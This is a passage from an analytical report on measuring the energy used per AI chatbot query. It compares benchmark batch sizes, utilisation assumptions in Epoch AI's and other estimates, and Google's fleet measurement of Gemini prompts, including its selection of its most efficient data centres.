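A configuration file on Hugging Face limits answers in AI Energy Score's text-generation test to ten tokens, and the record of another Hugging Face run lists ten as both the minimum and the maximum. The results for small models fit this limit. Llama 3.1 8B used 17.38 Wh per 1,000 queries, or about 63 joules per query. That is enough only for a very short answer, since an unbatched token in the idealised H100 example uses 3.3 joules, so ten tokens would use 33 joules and 300 tokens about 1,000.

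The 70B result fits much less well. The model's weights take up 140 GB, so the same method gives about 29 joules per unbatched token and 0.08 Wh for ten tokens. The measured 1.72 Wh is 21 times as much. Either this test allowed much longer answers (about 210 tokens would be enough) or something besides the small batch wasted a lot of energy.

Other entries on the leaderboard point to a problem with large models in particular. Llama 3 70B used about 99 times as much energy as Llama 3.1 8B, with only about nine times as many parameters. It also used 31 times as much as Yi-1.5-34B, which is half its size. Unlike the 34B model, it doesn't fit on one H100, so the way the test software splits a model across GPUs may be responsible, but no cause is given on the leaderboard. Apertus-70B, which is the same size as Llama 3 70B, used 0.70 Wh, well under half as much.

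Energy per query on the leaderboard also depends heavily on the task, even when the batch size stays at 1. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus used 0.018 Wh per query in the text-generation test and over 500 times as much, 9.5 Wh, in the reasoning test, probably because its answers there were longer.

Batching must account for a good part of the 43-fold ratio, since processing a few dozen requests together instead of one at a time can cut energy per token more than tenfold. But the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of batching, because the tests also used different software and probably very different answer lengths, and the 70B result has an unexplained excess. A reliable measurement would change only the batch size, as the sweeps in *Where Do the Joules Go?* do.

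### Why a benchmark might fix the batch size at 1

AI Energy Score acknowledges that large services use bigger batches and says it fixes the batch size at 1 to make the comparison fair. This is reasonable for a rating scheme because the best batch size depends on the GPU's memory, the length of the answers and how long users will wait, not on the model alone. If testers chose their own batch sizes, the ratings would partly reflect those choices. A batch size of 1 is also easy to reproduce, which helps a scheme that accepts results from companies with secret models.

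Chung and colleagues object that a batch size of 1 does not reflect how services run in practice. They also write that the other benchmarks aren't "fundamentally wrong" and serve different purposes.

Batch size can even change which of two models uses less energy. Chung and colleagues compared two Microsoft models, Phi-3 Mini with 3.8 billion parameters and Phi-3 Small with 7 billion. Mini needs three times as much memory for its KV cache, so fewer requests fit in a batch. As the batch size grew, Small began to use less energy per answer than Mini, despite being the larger model. A test that runs one request at a time could therefore lead a buyer to choose the less efficient model for a busy service.

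The fixed batch size also causes a problem when scores that work for ranking models on one test are used to estimate a product's total consumption. AI Energy Score suggests multiplying the energy per query by the number of queries, adding the energy used by the rest of the server and then applying PUE. The result is correct for a service that never batches queries, but it could be far too high for a large chatbot.

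Benchmarks can avoid choosing a single batch size by publishing results for a range of them, as ML.ENERGY and TokenPowerBench (Niu et al.) do. Readers can then pick the batch size closest to that of the service in question. Hugging Face has also said that the AI Energy Score team is studying how batching and answer length affect energy use.

### Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, step by step

Epoch AI calculated GPT-4o's energy per query from an estimate of the arithmetic involved. Utilisation enters the calculation twice, with two different meanings.

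1. Generating a token takes about two calculations for every parameter the model uses. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters and uses a quarter of them for each token. That makes 100 billion active parameters and 200 billion calculations per token.
2. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 100 trillion calculations.
3. An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second at 16-bit precision. At full speed it would finish the answer in 0.1 seconds.
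4. Epoch AI assumes that the chip achieves 10% of its peak arithmetic, which raises the time to about one second. (The chip works on many answers together, so this is each answer's share of its time. The user waits longer.)
5. With its share of the server and the building, each H100 can draw up to 1,500 watts. Epoch AI assumes an average of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.
6. One second at 1,050 watts is 1,050 joules, or about 0.29 Wh, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.3.

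Energy per query is inversely proportional to the 10% in the fourth step, so the result changes a lot if that assumption is wrong.

| Share of peak arithmetic | H100 time per answer | Energy per query at 1,050 W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 seconds | 0.59 Wh |
| 10% | 1.0 second | 0.29 Wh |
| 30% | 0.34 seconds | 0.10 Wh |

The table somewhat exaggerates the effect because it keeps power fixed, while a chip that does more arithmetic also draws more power. If, for illustration, average power were 750 watts at 5% utilisation and the full 1,500 watts at 30%, the results would be 0.42 and 0.14 Wh, a threefold range instead of a sixfold one.

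Epoch AI supports its 10% utilisation estimate with two arguments. The first is that developers often reach 30–50% when training models, and generating text uses less of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The second is based on prices. Companies that sell access to open models compete closely, so their prices should be near their costs. Renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour. If the chip ran at its full 8-bit speed, generating a million tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents, but the average price was $3.50.

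Epoch AI takes this to mean utilisation of roughly 10%. Taken literally, the prices imply about 6% of the 8-bit peak. But the energy calculation uses the 16-bit peak, which is half as high, so the same output is about 13% of that peak. Using 13% in the fourth step gives 0.23 Wh. The price argument therefore supports Epoch AI's assumption fairly well if the companies make no profit. If they do make a profit, their costs are lower than their prices and their utilisation is higher than 13%.

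A price also has to cover the hours when a rented chip is idle. The 13% therefore partly reflects how much of the day the hardware is busy, whereas the 70% for power comes from experiments with a steady stream of requests. Epoch AI notes that its estimate ignores idle periods, which would lower the GPUs' average power. Combining the two percentages probably makes the estimate a little too high.

In the idealised H100 example, one request uses 1/295 of the chip's arithmetic capacity, so 10% utilisation corresponds to a batch of about 30 simultaneous requests. A model like the assumed GPT-4o would need up to 120, because different requests use different parts of the weights and the chip has to read them all. Both batch sizes are ordinary for a busy service.

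The estimate depends about as much on answer length as on utilisation. Epoch AI cites a set of chatbot conversations in which the average response was just under 270 tokens. Using that length instead of 500 tokens lowers the estimate to 0.16 Wh, almost as large a reduction as doubling the utilisation would give.

### The same word in other calculations

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) start from the speed that customers of commercial models experience. They multiply the time a model takes to answer by an estimate of the power its server draws, then divide by the number of requests sharing that server. They assume that a large model occupies eight GPUs drawing 45–60% of their maximum power, and that the server processes eight requests at once (a batch size of 8). For a server with eight H100s, these assumptions assign each request about 0.7 kilowatts, including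 the building's overhead. Their estimate for a short, 300-token answer from GPT-4o is 0.42 Wh, equivalent to about two seconds at that power.

Customers can measure the speed of a service but not its batch size, and the estimated energy per query is inversely proportional to the batch size. If GPT-4o's servers had handled 16 requests at once at the same speed and power, the estimate would be 0.21 Wh. Jegham and colleagues argue that real batches stay below 16 because most services begin to answer within a second. That limit seems low, since the H100 tests in *Where Do the Joules Go?* reached a batch size of 128 with at most 50 milliseconds between tokens. But a service that generates text much faster than that may well need smaller batches.

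The method also leaves out the idle power of GPUs that no model is using, which is an error in the other direction and lowers the estimate. The result of 0.42 Wh is close to Epoch AI's 0.3 Wh, but the two calculations assume very different loads, so their agreement is weak evidence for either assumption.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) also starts from observed speed. It tracks 78 endpoints, each a particular model as offered by one provider. To estimate energy per token, it multiplies the hardware's rated power by a utilisation factor and by PUE, then divides by tokens per second. The utilisation factor is 70% unless the provider publishes a value. Where there is uncertainty, the paper deliberately uses assumptions that give a higher estimate.

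The formula has no separate term for batch size, so a lot depends on which speed goes into it. The leaderboard's default is the speed of a single user's stream. Dividing a whole chip's power by one user's speed would overstate the energy by roughly the number of users sharing the chip. For 19 endpoints serving OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Gao and colleagues calculate between 0.18 and 0.62 joules per token. This range shows how much the speeds and hardware differ, but nobody metered the electricity. (Elsewhere the paper puts a token on an H100 at 0.1 to 1 watt-hours, which must be a slip for joules. A 300-token answer would otherwise use at least 30 Wh.)

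*Breaking the ICE* (Sikand, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), from a group at the consulting company Accenture, uses the lowest percentage in its method for estimating carbon emissions. The method multiplies the number of GPUs by their rated power, the running time and a "hardware utilization" of 26%, taken from a study of BLOOM's footprint. The 26% is probably the same quantity as the roughly 25% of rated power that Epoch AI reports for BLOOM. The method also assumes a batch size of 1.

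Sikand and colleagues compared their energy estimates with 46 measurements from another benchmark and found an average error of about 15%. That is a good result, but they assumed a batch size of 1 here too, so we can't infer from it how accurate the method would be for a busy service. They acknowledge that popular services may batch their requests.

| Calculation | Assumption | What it measures | Effect of a higher value on estimated energy |
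|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 10% | Share of peak arithmetic | Lower |
| Epoch AI | 70% | Share of maximum power | Higher |
| Jegham and colleagues | 45–60% for large models | Share of maximum GPU power | Higher |
| Jegham and colleagues | 8 | Batch size | Lower |
| Gao and colleagues | 70% | Share of rated power | Higher |
| Sikand and colleagues | 26% | Multiplier on rated power | Higher |

Using a utilisation percentage from one calculation in another can therefore make the estimate very inaccurate. Replacing Epoch AI's 10% with Accenture's 26% would lower the GPT-4o estimate from 0.29 to 0.11 Wh, as if the chips were much busier, even though the 26% comes from a system handling very little work.

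Some calculations assume that GPUs always draw their maximum power. Michigan Engineering (2026) notes that this gives only an upper limit on energy use. Chung and colleagues found that it overstated their measurement for one small coding model by a factor of 4.1. The error is usually smaller for image generators, which keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy and so run close to its rated power.

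### Errors in two directions

Two research teams seem to disagree about whether published figures are too high or too low. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft write that estimates from non-production settings overstate energy per query by a factor of 4 to 20. Elsworth and colleagues at Google write that existing methods leave out important sources of energy use, which would make the resulting estimates too low.

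The range of 4 to 20 seems to come from three comparisons with Microsoft's own model of a busy service.

| Model | Estimate without batching | Microsoft's estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (IEA, 2025) | 2.25 Wh | 0.63 Wh | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (AI Energy Score, adjusted to 8-bit) | 1.01 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (IEA, 2025) | 1.25 Wh | 0.06 Wh | 21 |

These comparisons support the general claim, but the exact factors are less reliable. The IEA figures are estimates, so two of the three ratios compare one calculation with another. Only the Llama ratio involves a measurement, and that is the 70B result with the unexplained excess and the uncertain answer length. An unknown share of the overstatement may therefore have nothing to do with batching. The direction of the error is much more certain than its size, because the controlled tests also show large savings from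 batching the first few dozen requests.

Google's claim is about which equipment gets measured. A meter on the GPU misses the energy used by the host, idle machines and cooling, however busy the GPU is. Chung and colleagues cite an estimate that GPUs account for 50–70% of the power a data centre provides for this kind of work, so including the rest would multiply a GPU-only figure by about 1.4 to 2. According to Elsworth and colleagues, AI Energy Score suggests allowing 30% for the host and a PUE of 1.2, which together multiply the figure by 1.56. Neither correction includes idle machines kept spare for incoming traffic.

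The two claims are compatible because load and boundary are separate choices. For Llama 3.1 70B, ML.ENERGY's 0.04 Wh becomes 0.06 to 0.08 Wh after the boundary correction of 1.4 to 2, close to Microsoft's estimate of 0.09 Wh. The same correction raises AI Energy Score's 1.72 Wh to between 2.5 and 3.4 Wh, even further above what a busy service would use, because the narrow boundary had partly offset the overestimate from the small batch.

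| Measurement or calculation | Effect of its load | Effect of its boundary | Likely overall error for a large chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | Too high: no batching and little traffic | Slightly too low: no cooling | Too high |
| AI Energy Score | Too high: no batching | Too low: GPUs only | Too high for the same answer length |
| Samsi and colleagues, 2023 | Probably too low: steadily busy GPUs | Too low: GPUs only | Too low for the same model and hardware |
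| ML.ENERGY | Too low: batch always full | Too low: GPUs only | Too low for the same model and hardware |
| Jegham and colleagues | Too high if real batches exceed 8 | Too low: no idle GPUs | Unclear |

The condition "for the same model and hardware" matters because a poorly tuned test can use more energy than a well-run service, even when the test runs a full batch. For Mixtral 8x22B, Oviedo and colleagues adjust a result from version 2.0 of ML.ENERGY and get 0.11 Wh. This is nearly twice their own estimate of 0.06 Wh, even though their estimate also covers the whole server and the building.

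## How Google measured a whole fleet

Google metered the machines running Gemini while they served real users, so it did not have to assume a load. Other researchers lack access to those machines, and MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data* describes this lack of access as the main obstacle to earlier attempts at direct measurement. Elsworth and colleagues published their method in August 2025 and reported that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, Google's name for the assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May of that year.

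### From power readings to energy per prompt

The basic unit in the study is an "AI computer", which consists of one or more trays of accelerators connected to a host tray. Google already collects data on these computers throughout its fleet. The method combines the data in six steps:

1. List every language model behind Gemini Apps. This includes supporting models that score, rank or classify text, or that help decide which model should answer a prompt.
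2. Match each model to its jobs (tagged computations) and to the computers assigned to run them.
3. Read the power of the host and accelerator trays at their power supplies. Benchmarks usually read the power of the chip alone, so a tray reading should cover somewhat more equipment.
4. Record how long each computer is reserved for a model, and how much of that time it is idle.
5. Multiply by the PUE of the campus where the computer stands.
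6. Add up the energy over a day or longer and divide it by the number of user prompts in the same period. Over a whole day, the few prompts that straddle the start or end make no real difference.

In the equations below, P_total is a computer's average power over an hour. It is the sum of the host's power, P_host, and the accelerators' power, P_accel. P_idle is the computer's power when idle. t_total is the time the computer is reserved for a model, and t_idle is the part of that time it spends idle. Σ means a sum over every computer and every hour.

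The last column gives an invented example. A computer is reserved for one hour and draws 4,000 watts on average, 3,000 in the accelerator trays and 1,000 in the host. It is idle for 15 minutes of that hour and draws 1,600 watts while idle. The campus has a PUE of 1.10.

| Energy | Equation | In words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | E_total = Σ P_total × t_total × PUE | Average power × reserved time × PUE | 4,400 Wh |
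| Overhead | E_overhead = Σ P_total × t_total × (PUE − 1) | The part the building adds | 400 Wh |
| Idle machines | E_idle = Σ P_idle × t_idle | Idle power × idle time | 400 Wh |
| Active machines | E_active = E_total − E_overhead − E_idle | The remainder | 3,600 Wh |
| Active accelerators | E_active × P_accel ÷ P_total | The accelerators' share of the remainder | 2,700 Wh |
| Active host | E_active × P_host ÷ P_total | The host's share of the remainder | 900 Wh |

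Dividing any of these by Q, the number of prompts, gives the energy per prompt. If the computer in the example answered 10,000 prompts in that hour, each prompt used 0.44 Wh: 0.27 for the accelerators, 0.09 for the host, 0.04 for idle time and 0.04 for overhead.

The split between accelerators and host is slightly rough because it uses average power over the whole hour, including idle minutes. The host probably draws a larger share of a computer's power when the accelerators are idle. If it drew half of the 1,600 idle watts in the example, the active host would have used 800 Wh instead of 900 and the active accelerators 2,800 Wh instead of 2,700, leaving the total unchanged.

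These equations give each model's average energy per prompt. The published 0.24 Wh is the average for the model that serves the middle prompt when Google ranks its models by that average. Elsworth and colleagues don't explain how they divide the energy of a supporting model, such as a classifier that checks every prompt before another model answers it.

### The parts of the 0.24 Wh

| Part | Energy per prompt | Share of total |
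|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Active host | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
| Data centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The accelerator part covers reading the prompt, generating the answer, and communication between accelerators in the same computer. A study that counted only this part would miss 42% of the electricity, so Elsworth and colleagues suggest multiplying the energy of active accelerators by 1.72 to estimate the total in a production service. Journalists at MIT Technology Review had used a larger multiplier, doubling ML.ENERGY's results.

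The host adds 43% to the accelerators' energy, which is more than the 30% that AI Energy Score suggests allowing. Leaving the host out also creates a bad incentive, because an operator could move some work from the accelerators to the host's ordinary processors and report a lower figure without saving any electricity.

Google counts the energy used by spare machines and by machines that are briefly idle between jobs, but only while they are assigned to Gemini's models. A company that left out this idle energy could double its reserve of spare machines and still report the same energy per prompt. According to Elsworth and colleagues, Google limits idling by moving models between machines in near-real time as demand changes.

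Idle machines account for 10% of the energy but a larger share of the time, because an idle computer draws less power than a busy one. If it draws a third as much, the published shares would mean that the computers serving Gemini were idle for a little over a quarter of their reserved time. Google hasn't published the actual proportion.

Overhead is small mainly because Google's data centers are efficient. Their average PUE is 1.09, compared with an average of 1.54 in a 2025 industry survey quoted by Brandt (2026) in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. At a PUE of 1.54, a prompt run on the same computers would use 0.34 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh, including 0.12 Wh of overhead. An estimate that left out overhead would be 0.22 Wh in both cases.

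### Where low utilisation shows up

The idle part, a tenth of Gemini's energy, includes only some of the energy that low utilisation adds. An accelerator working on a small batch counts as active, but it uses more energy per prompt than one with a full batch. Google's method assigns that extra energy to the accelerator and host parts.

The computer from the example might receive only 2,000 prompts in an hour at night, but so steadily that it is never idle. Its average power could easily still be 4,000 watts, because power falls little when the batches get smaller. Energy per prompt would then be five times as high as with 10,000 prompts, while the idle part would fall to zero.

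The 0.14 Wh already reflects how busy the accelerators were, including quiet hours when they ran small batches. Multiplying Google's 0.24 Wh by an allowance for low utilisation would count the same loss twice. The breakdown doesn't show how much lower the figure would be if every accelerator always had a full batch, because Google has published neither its batch sizes nor its average utilisation.

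### What Google leaves out

Elsworth and colleagues exclude external networks and users' devices, which Google doesn't control, and leave training and data storage to future work. They also exclude the network inside Google's data centres as negligible, though Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that they give no upper limit for its energy use. The news site The Decoder adds that long prompts and files put more strain on the links between machines, but accepts that the effect may be minor for simple text. Leaving out this network probably doesn't change the result much. Even if it used 5% as much electricity as the computers, the median prompt would take about 0.25 Wh.

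The method also seems to leave out servers that run no language model, because it starts from a list of models and counts the computers assigned to them. If Gemini searches the web before answering, for example, the estimate probably omits the electricity used by the search engine's servers. This would matter for only some prompts.

Training is probably still the largest omission, but the Gemini models that Google measured have no public estimate comparable to Epoch AI's for GPT-4o.

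### A 33-fold fall in one year

Google reported that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) gives the starting value as 7.91 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to model improvements and a factor of 1.4 to better machine utilisation. The product is about 32, which matches the reported 33 apart from rounding.

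| | Energy per median prompt |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 7.91 Wh |
| With the utilisation gain only (÷ 1.4) | 5.65 Wh |
| With the model improvements only (÷ 23) | 0.34 Wh |
| May 2025, with both | 0.24 Wh |

This comparison suggests that utilisation is not the main factor in energy per query. Better models alone would have achieved most of the reduction in the median prompt's energy use, whereas better utilisation alone would have left it above 5 Wh.

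The division between the two factors is less clean than it looks, however. Under model improvements one would expect to find more efficient designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, and smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. But Elsworth and colleagues also write that smaller models allow Google to use larger batches while still answering quickly enough. Some of the energy saved by batching may therefore be part of the factor of 23. They don't define the two categories precisely enough to tell, and they don't list a separate factor for newer chips. (Google's statement that its Ironwood chip is 30 times as energy-efficient as an earlier one compares it with the first TPU it offered to the public, so it says nothing about this particular year.)

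The starting point was also high. The median Gemini prompt in May 2024 used 7.91 Wh, more than twice the 3 Wh that de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT a year earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4o that same month, and Epoch AI estimates that a typical query to it uses 0.3 Wh. If both numbers are about right, Gemini used about 26 times as much energy per prompt as GPT-4o. In that case, much of the fall may have come from replacing a model with unusually high energy use, which a company can't do every year.

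The median can also jump when a different model starts serving the middle prompt. The 33-fold fall therefore does not mean that every Gemini prompt now uses 33 times less energy, or that other companies' services improved at the same rate.

### Why Google prefers to measure in production

Google's main argument is that a benchmark cannot show how much energy a service uses. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) write that chip utilisation in production can be far below the theoretical maximum. They describe calculations that count only active machines as "theoretical efficiency instead of true operating efficiency at scale". They give Google's own benchmark-style figure of 0.10 Wh as an example and call it optimistic at best.

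Elsworth and colleagues also argue that a production service may be more efficient than a benchmark because it can batch prompts from many users. This argument applies to benchmarks that process one request at a time, but not to those that keep every batch full. Measuring the service in production avoids guessing where its load falls between those two extremes.

Google's researchers give two further reasons why their result for Gemini is lower than many published estimates. Google knows how many prompts it served, so it doesn't need to infer the number. The researchers also think the open models used in benchmarks are probably not the most efficient available for the quality of their answers. The study doesn't test this second claim, and fleet data alone can't test it, because Gemini also differs from those models in its chips, software and traffic.

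A broad boundary is also meant to improve incentives. If the reported figure includes the host, spare machines and cooling, an engineering team gets credit for savings in any of them. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't control for differences in hardware and is harder to carry out than a benchmark. ML.ENERGY is more useful for choosing between two open models to run on the same server, but finding out what Gemini consumes requires the fleet measurement.

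### Objections to the disclosure

Google's most important omission is the length of the prompts and answers. Mytton notes that Google doesn't define a prompt precisely, and asks it to report energy per token. The 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules, would be 2.9 joules per output token if the typical answer had 300 tokens, but 0.86 joules if it had 1,000. Without the token counts, the figure can't be compared directly with benchmark results.

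Google also doesn't name the models or publish the share of prompts each one handles. The Decoder objects that it is unclear whether the figure includes reasoning models, which produce many more tokens. The method covers all models behind Gemini Apps, so any reasoning models in the app should have been part of the ranking. But if they handled only a minority of prompts, they would hardly affect the median. The Decoder reports that the number of tokens Google processed across all its AI products more than doubled between May and June 2025, to 980 trillion, and suspects reasoning was the cause. If so, the typical prompt may have become more demanding soon after the measurement.

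The 0.24 Wh figure covers only text prompts in Gemini Apps. It excludes image and video generation, AI answers in Google Search, and the models Google sells to other companies. This is a fair limit for a study of one product, but it makes the figure a poor estimate for Google AI queries in general, especially for tasks that involve long documents or video.

Without the number of prompts, nobody outside Google can work out Gemini's total consumption or check the division that produces the energy per prompt. The Decoder considers the total the real issue and calls Google's comparison with nine seconds of television "classic PR". The criticism of the comparison seems a little harsh, since people do ask what a single prompt uses. But the total can't be inferred from a fall in energy per prompt. Brandt reports that Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, though that increase covers all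 of Google's activities, and Gemini's share is not public.

Mytton also points out that Google rents space in data centres run by other companies, and it is unclear whether the measurement includes any Gemini computers there. Those buildings may have a higher PUE than Google's own. But even if all of Gemini ran in buildings with the industry's average PUE, the figure would rise only to the 0.34 Wh calculated above.

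Outsiders can't repeat the measurement because they would need Google's power readings, its records of which computers ran which models, and its prompt counts. Vahdat and Dean state in a footnote that no independent third party has verified the data behind the year-on-year comparison. The published figures are consistent with each other, since a PUE of 1.09 implies that overhead is 8% of the total, as reported. But checking them this way would not reveal an error in which computers were assigned to Gemini.

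Google benefits from a low figure, so its estimate warrants some caution. But it led with 0.24 Wh when it could have published only 0.10 Wh and described the method behind it as standard practice. Google also explained its method in detail, which makes its disclosure much more useful than OpenAI's single number, even without an audit.

### The search for a newer measurement

By December 2026, Google's measurement was 19 months old, and the company had not replaced it. Vahdat and colleagues repeated the 0.24 Wh figure in April 2026. Google published its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) on 30 June, but neither its published highlights nor Brandt's announcement contains a new figure for energy per prompt. The Heart of Tech's *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*, a newsletter account of the full report, mentions only the 33-fold fall reported earlier. *Innovating across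 our operations and supply chain*, a page on Google's sustainability site, still compares May 2024 with May 2025.

Bahi's October 2026 database contains no fleet measurement from any operator other than Google. Microsoft also operates a large fleet, but the company's study, by Oviedo and colleagues, is a calculation, not a measurement.

Companies also publish other environmental data, and Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports a ranking of their transparency by Alex de Vries-Gao, the researcher behind the old 3 Wh estimate. He put Meta first, Google and Microsoft roughly level in second, and Amazon last. But Bahi lists no measured energy per query from Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, so a company can rank well on general transparency without disclosing how much energy one AI answer uses.

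*Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026), the closest newer work, reports measurements from a single, much smaller data centre operation. It divides energy use among busy GPUs, idle GPUs, ordinary processors and other equipment, then corrects for PUE. Google's study used nearly the same categories, but these results are per 1,000 tokens, which makes them easier to compare with benchmarks. When the researchers ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on eight GPUs instead of two, output stayed at about 1,500 tokens a second while the energy used by the active GPUs rose 2.33-fold. They could detect this waste because they controlled how many GPUs each model used, whereas Google's published average combines the well-sized and badly sized parts of its fleet.

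## What happens when only the most efficient data centres are sampled

Google calculated its benchmark-style figure of 0.10 Wh from the same fleet data as its 0.24 Wh figure. It counted only the active accelerators, and only in the 10% of data centres with the lowest daily average energy per prompt. Benchmarks commonly count accelerators alone, but it is unusual to choose data centres by the quantity being measured.

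Elsworth and colleagues wanted a figure for Gemini they could compare with published benchmarks, so they looked for the part of the fleet that most resembled a fully loaded test. They expected the sites with the lowest energy per prompt to have higher utilisation than the rest.

They don't say how many data centres serve Gemini, what share of prompts the chosen sites handled, or whether they chose the sites again each day. In Google's public announcement, Vahdat and Dean don't mention the choice of sites and present 0.10 Wh as the result of counting only active chips. Someone who read only the announcement would conclude that the host, idle machines and cooling multiply a prompt's energy by 2.4, when across the whole fleet they multiply it by 1.7.

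### Splitting the 2.4-fold gap

Elsworth and colleagues publish the same four-part breakdown of energy use for the most efficient sites as for the fleet, but the 0.10 Wh estimate includes only the accelerators' energy.

| Energy per median prompt | Most efficient 10% of sites | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.10 Wh | 0.14 Wh |
| Active host | 0.04 Wh | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
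| Data centre overhead | 0.01 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Sum of the parts | 0.17 Wh | 0.24 Wh |

Narrowing the boundary lowers the fleet figure by a factor of 1.7, and sampling only the most efficient data centres lowers it by another factor of 1.4, for a combined factor of 2.4.

Subtraction is a poor way to divide the gap between the two changes, because the answer depends on which comes first. If Google narrows the boundary first, the choice of sites accounts for 0.04 of the 0.14 Wh difference, or 29%. If it chooses the sites first, the total falls from 0.24 to 0.17 Wh, and the choice of sites accounts for half. The ratio is 1.4 in both cases, so it makes more sense to compare the factors on a logarithmic scale:

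share due to the choice of sites = ln 1.4 ÷ ln 2.4 = 0.34 ÷ 0.88 = 38%

The boundary accounts for the other 62%, including idle machines, which a benchmark leaves out. But a fleet has idle machines because it isn't fully used, so they could just as well count as a utilisation effect. The shares would then be about half each.

Utilisation accounts for only about half of the gap between Google's two figures, and so doesn't dominate it, even on the generous assumption that the idle machines and the whole effect of choosing sites both count as utilisation.

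Rounding makes the split less certain than it looks. A published 0.10 Wh could be anywhere from 0.095 to 0.105 Wh, and a published 0.14 Wh from 0.135 to 0.145 Wh. The factor of 1.4 could therefore be between 1.29 and 1.53, and the 38% between 30% and 47%. Google also reports that accelerators use 58% of the fleet total, which narrows the latter range to 31–43%. The boundary remains the larger factor throughout, but if idle machines are counted under utilisation, rounding alone could determine which factor is larger.

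The 0.17 Wh in the table is a sum of rounded numbers, but two other calculations give the same value. Bahi multiplies the 0.10 Wh by 1.72, Google's ratio of total energy to accelerator energy. The other calculation uses Google's carbon data. Elsworth and colleagues give 0.016 grams of electricity-related CO₂ per prompt for the efficient sites and use an emission factor of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which implies 0.17 Wh.

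The carbon figure published alongside the 0.10 Wh therefore seems to cover the whole server and building, while the energy figure covers only the accelerators. The carbon figure for the accelerators alone would be about 0.009 grams. Dividing Google's published carbon by its published energy would give a carbon intensity 1.7 times the one Google assumes for its electricity.

### Why low energy use does not prove high utilisation

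Google's case for using the most efficient sites as a stand-in for a benchmark has four steps:

1. Benchmarks run their accelerators at high utilisation.
2. A highly utilised accelerator uses less energy per prompt.
3. The data centres with the lowest energy per prompt are therefore the ones with the highest utilisation.
4. The accelerators in those data centres therefore use about as much energy per prompt as a benchmark of Gemini would measure.

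The 0.10 Wh figure can approximate only benchmarks that run at high utilisation, such as ML.ENERGY, and not AI Energy Score, which does not. Utilisation is well known to affect energy use, at least when the chips, model and prompts stay the same.

The weak point is the inference from low energy to high utilisation. A car that used little fuel on a trip may have had a careful driver, but it may also have had a small engine or a short way to go. Data centres can likewise use little energy per prompt for several reasons:

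- Newer chips. A site with the latest accelerators can use less energy than an older site that is equally busy.
- A different mix of models. A site that mainly serves small models will have a low average. The model that serves the middle prompt there may also be smaller than the one that serves the middle prompt across the fleet.
- Shorter prompts and answers. Sites that serve different regions or hours of the day may receive different kinds of requests.
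- A lucky day. Energy per prompt varies from day to day, and the lowest tenth will tend to include sites that happened to have a good one.

Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the sites are chosen by the quantity under study. The selected sites are certain to have low energy per prompt, whatever the cause. The 1.4-fold difference is therefore between Google's best sites and its average, and utilisation is only one possible explanation for it.

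Better cooling can't explain much of the difference between 0.10 and 0.14 Wh. Both figures exclude cooling, so cooling could only have affected which sites were selected. Google's sites also differ little in cooling efficiency. *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, an older Google web page, lists an annual PUE of 1.09 for the campus in Douglas County, Georgia, and 1.10 for the one in Lenoir, North Carolina.

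Using Google's own data, Elsworth and colleagues attribute the much higher energy use of some prompts to low model utilisation and high token counts. If both raise energy per prompt, a list of the lowest-energy sites could favour busy sites and sites with short prompts.

Their estimates of emissions from making the hardware are 0.007 grams per prompt at the efficient sites and 0.010 grams across the fleet. These emissions depend mainly on how long a prompt occupies a machine, so a prompt probably took roughly 30% less machine time at the efficient sites. Fuller batches would reduce machine time, but so would faster chips, smaller models or shorter answers.

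The energy used by idle machines might have helped settle the matter, since busier sites should have less idle time. But Google reports 0.02 Wh per prompt for both the efficient sites and the fleet. At that precision, the efficient sites' figure could be 40% below the fleet's or slightly above it.

Google sampled the tenth of its sites with the lowest energy per prompt, so no other tenth could fall below the fleet average by more than a factor of 1.4. Accelerators at the busiest tenth would therefore use at least 0.10 Wh per prompt, and probably no more than the fleet's 0.14 Wh. This range is 0% to 29% below the fleet average.

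This limit applies to whole data centres, not to a benchmark. Even the busiest data centre probably has quiet hours, which Google's full-day averages would include, so a saturated test of the same model on the same chips could come out below 0.10 Wh. Estimating a benchmark result from busy sites is therefore also uncertain, and the error probably goes in the opposite direction.

(The factor of 1.4 that Google credits to better machine utilisation between May 2024 and May 2025 is a separate number. It compares two dates, while this one compares two groups of sites in the same month, so their agreement doesn't confirm either.)

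In Google's defence, the method was easy to apply because the company already measured energy per prompt at every site. It also avoided having to choose among the many definitions of utilisation. Google used the figure mainly to warn that narrow methods give results that are too low, which is true whether the selected sites were busy or merely had better chips. That difference matters, though, when someone uses the 1.4 to measure the effect of utilisation.

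### How far this selection can lower an average

A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose that all data centres serve the same number of prompts and that their energy per prompt follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. This distribution is commonly used for quantities that can't be negative and have a few very high values.

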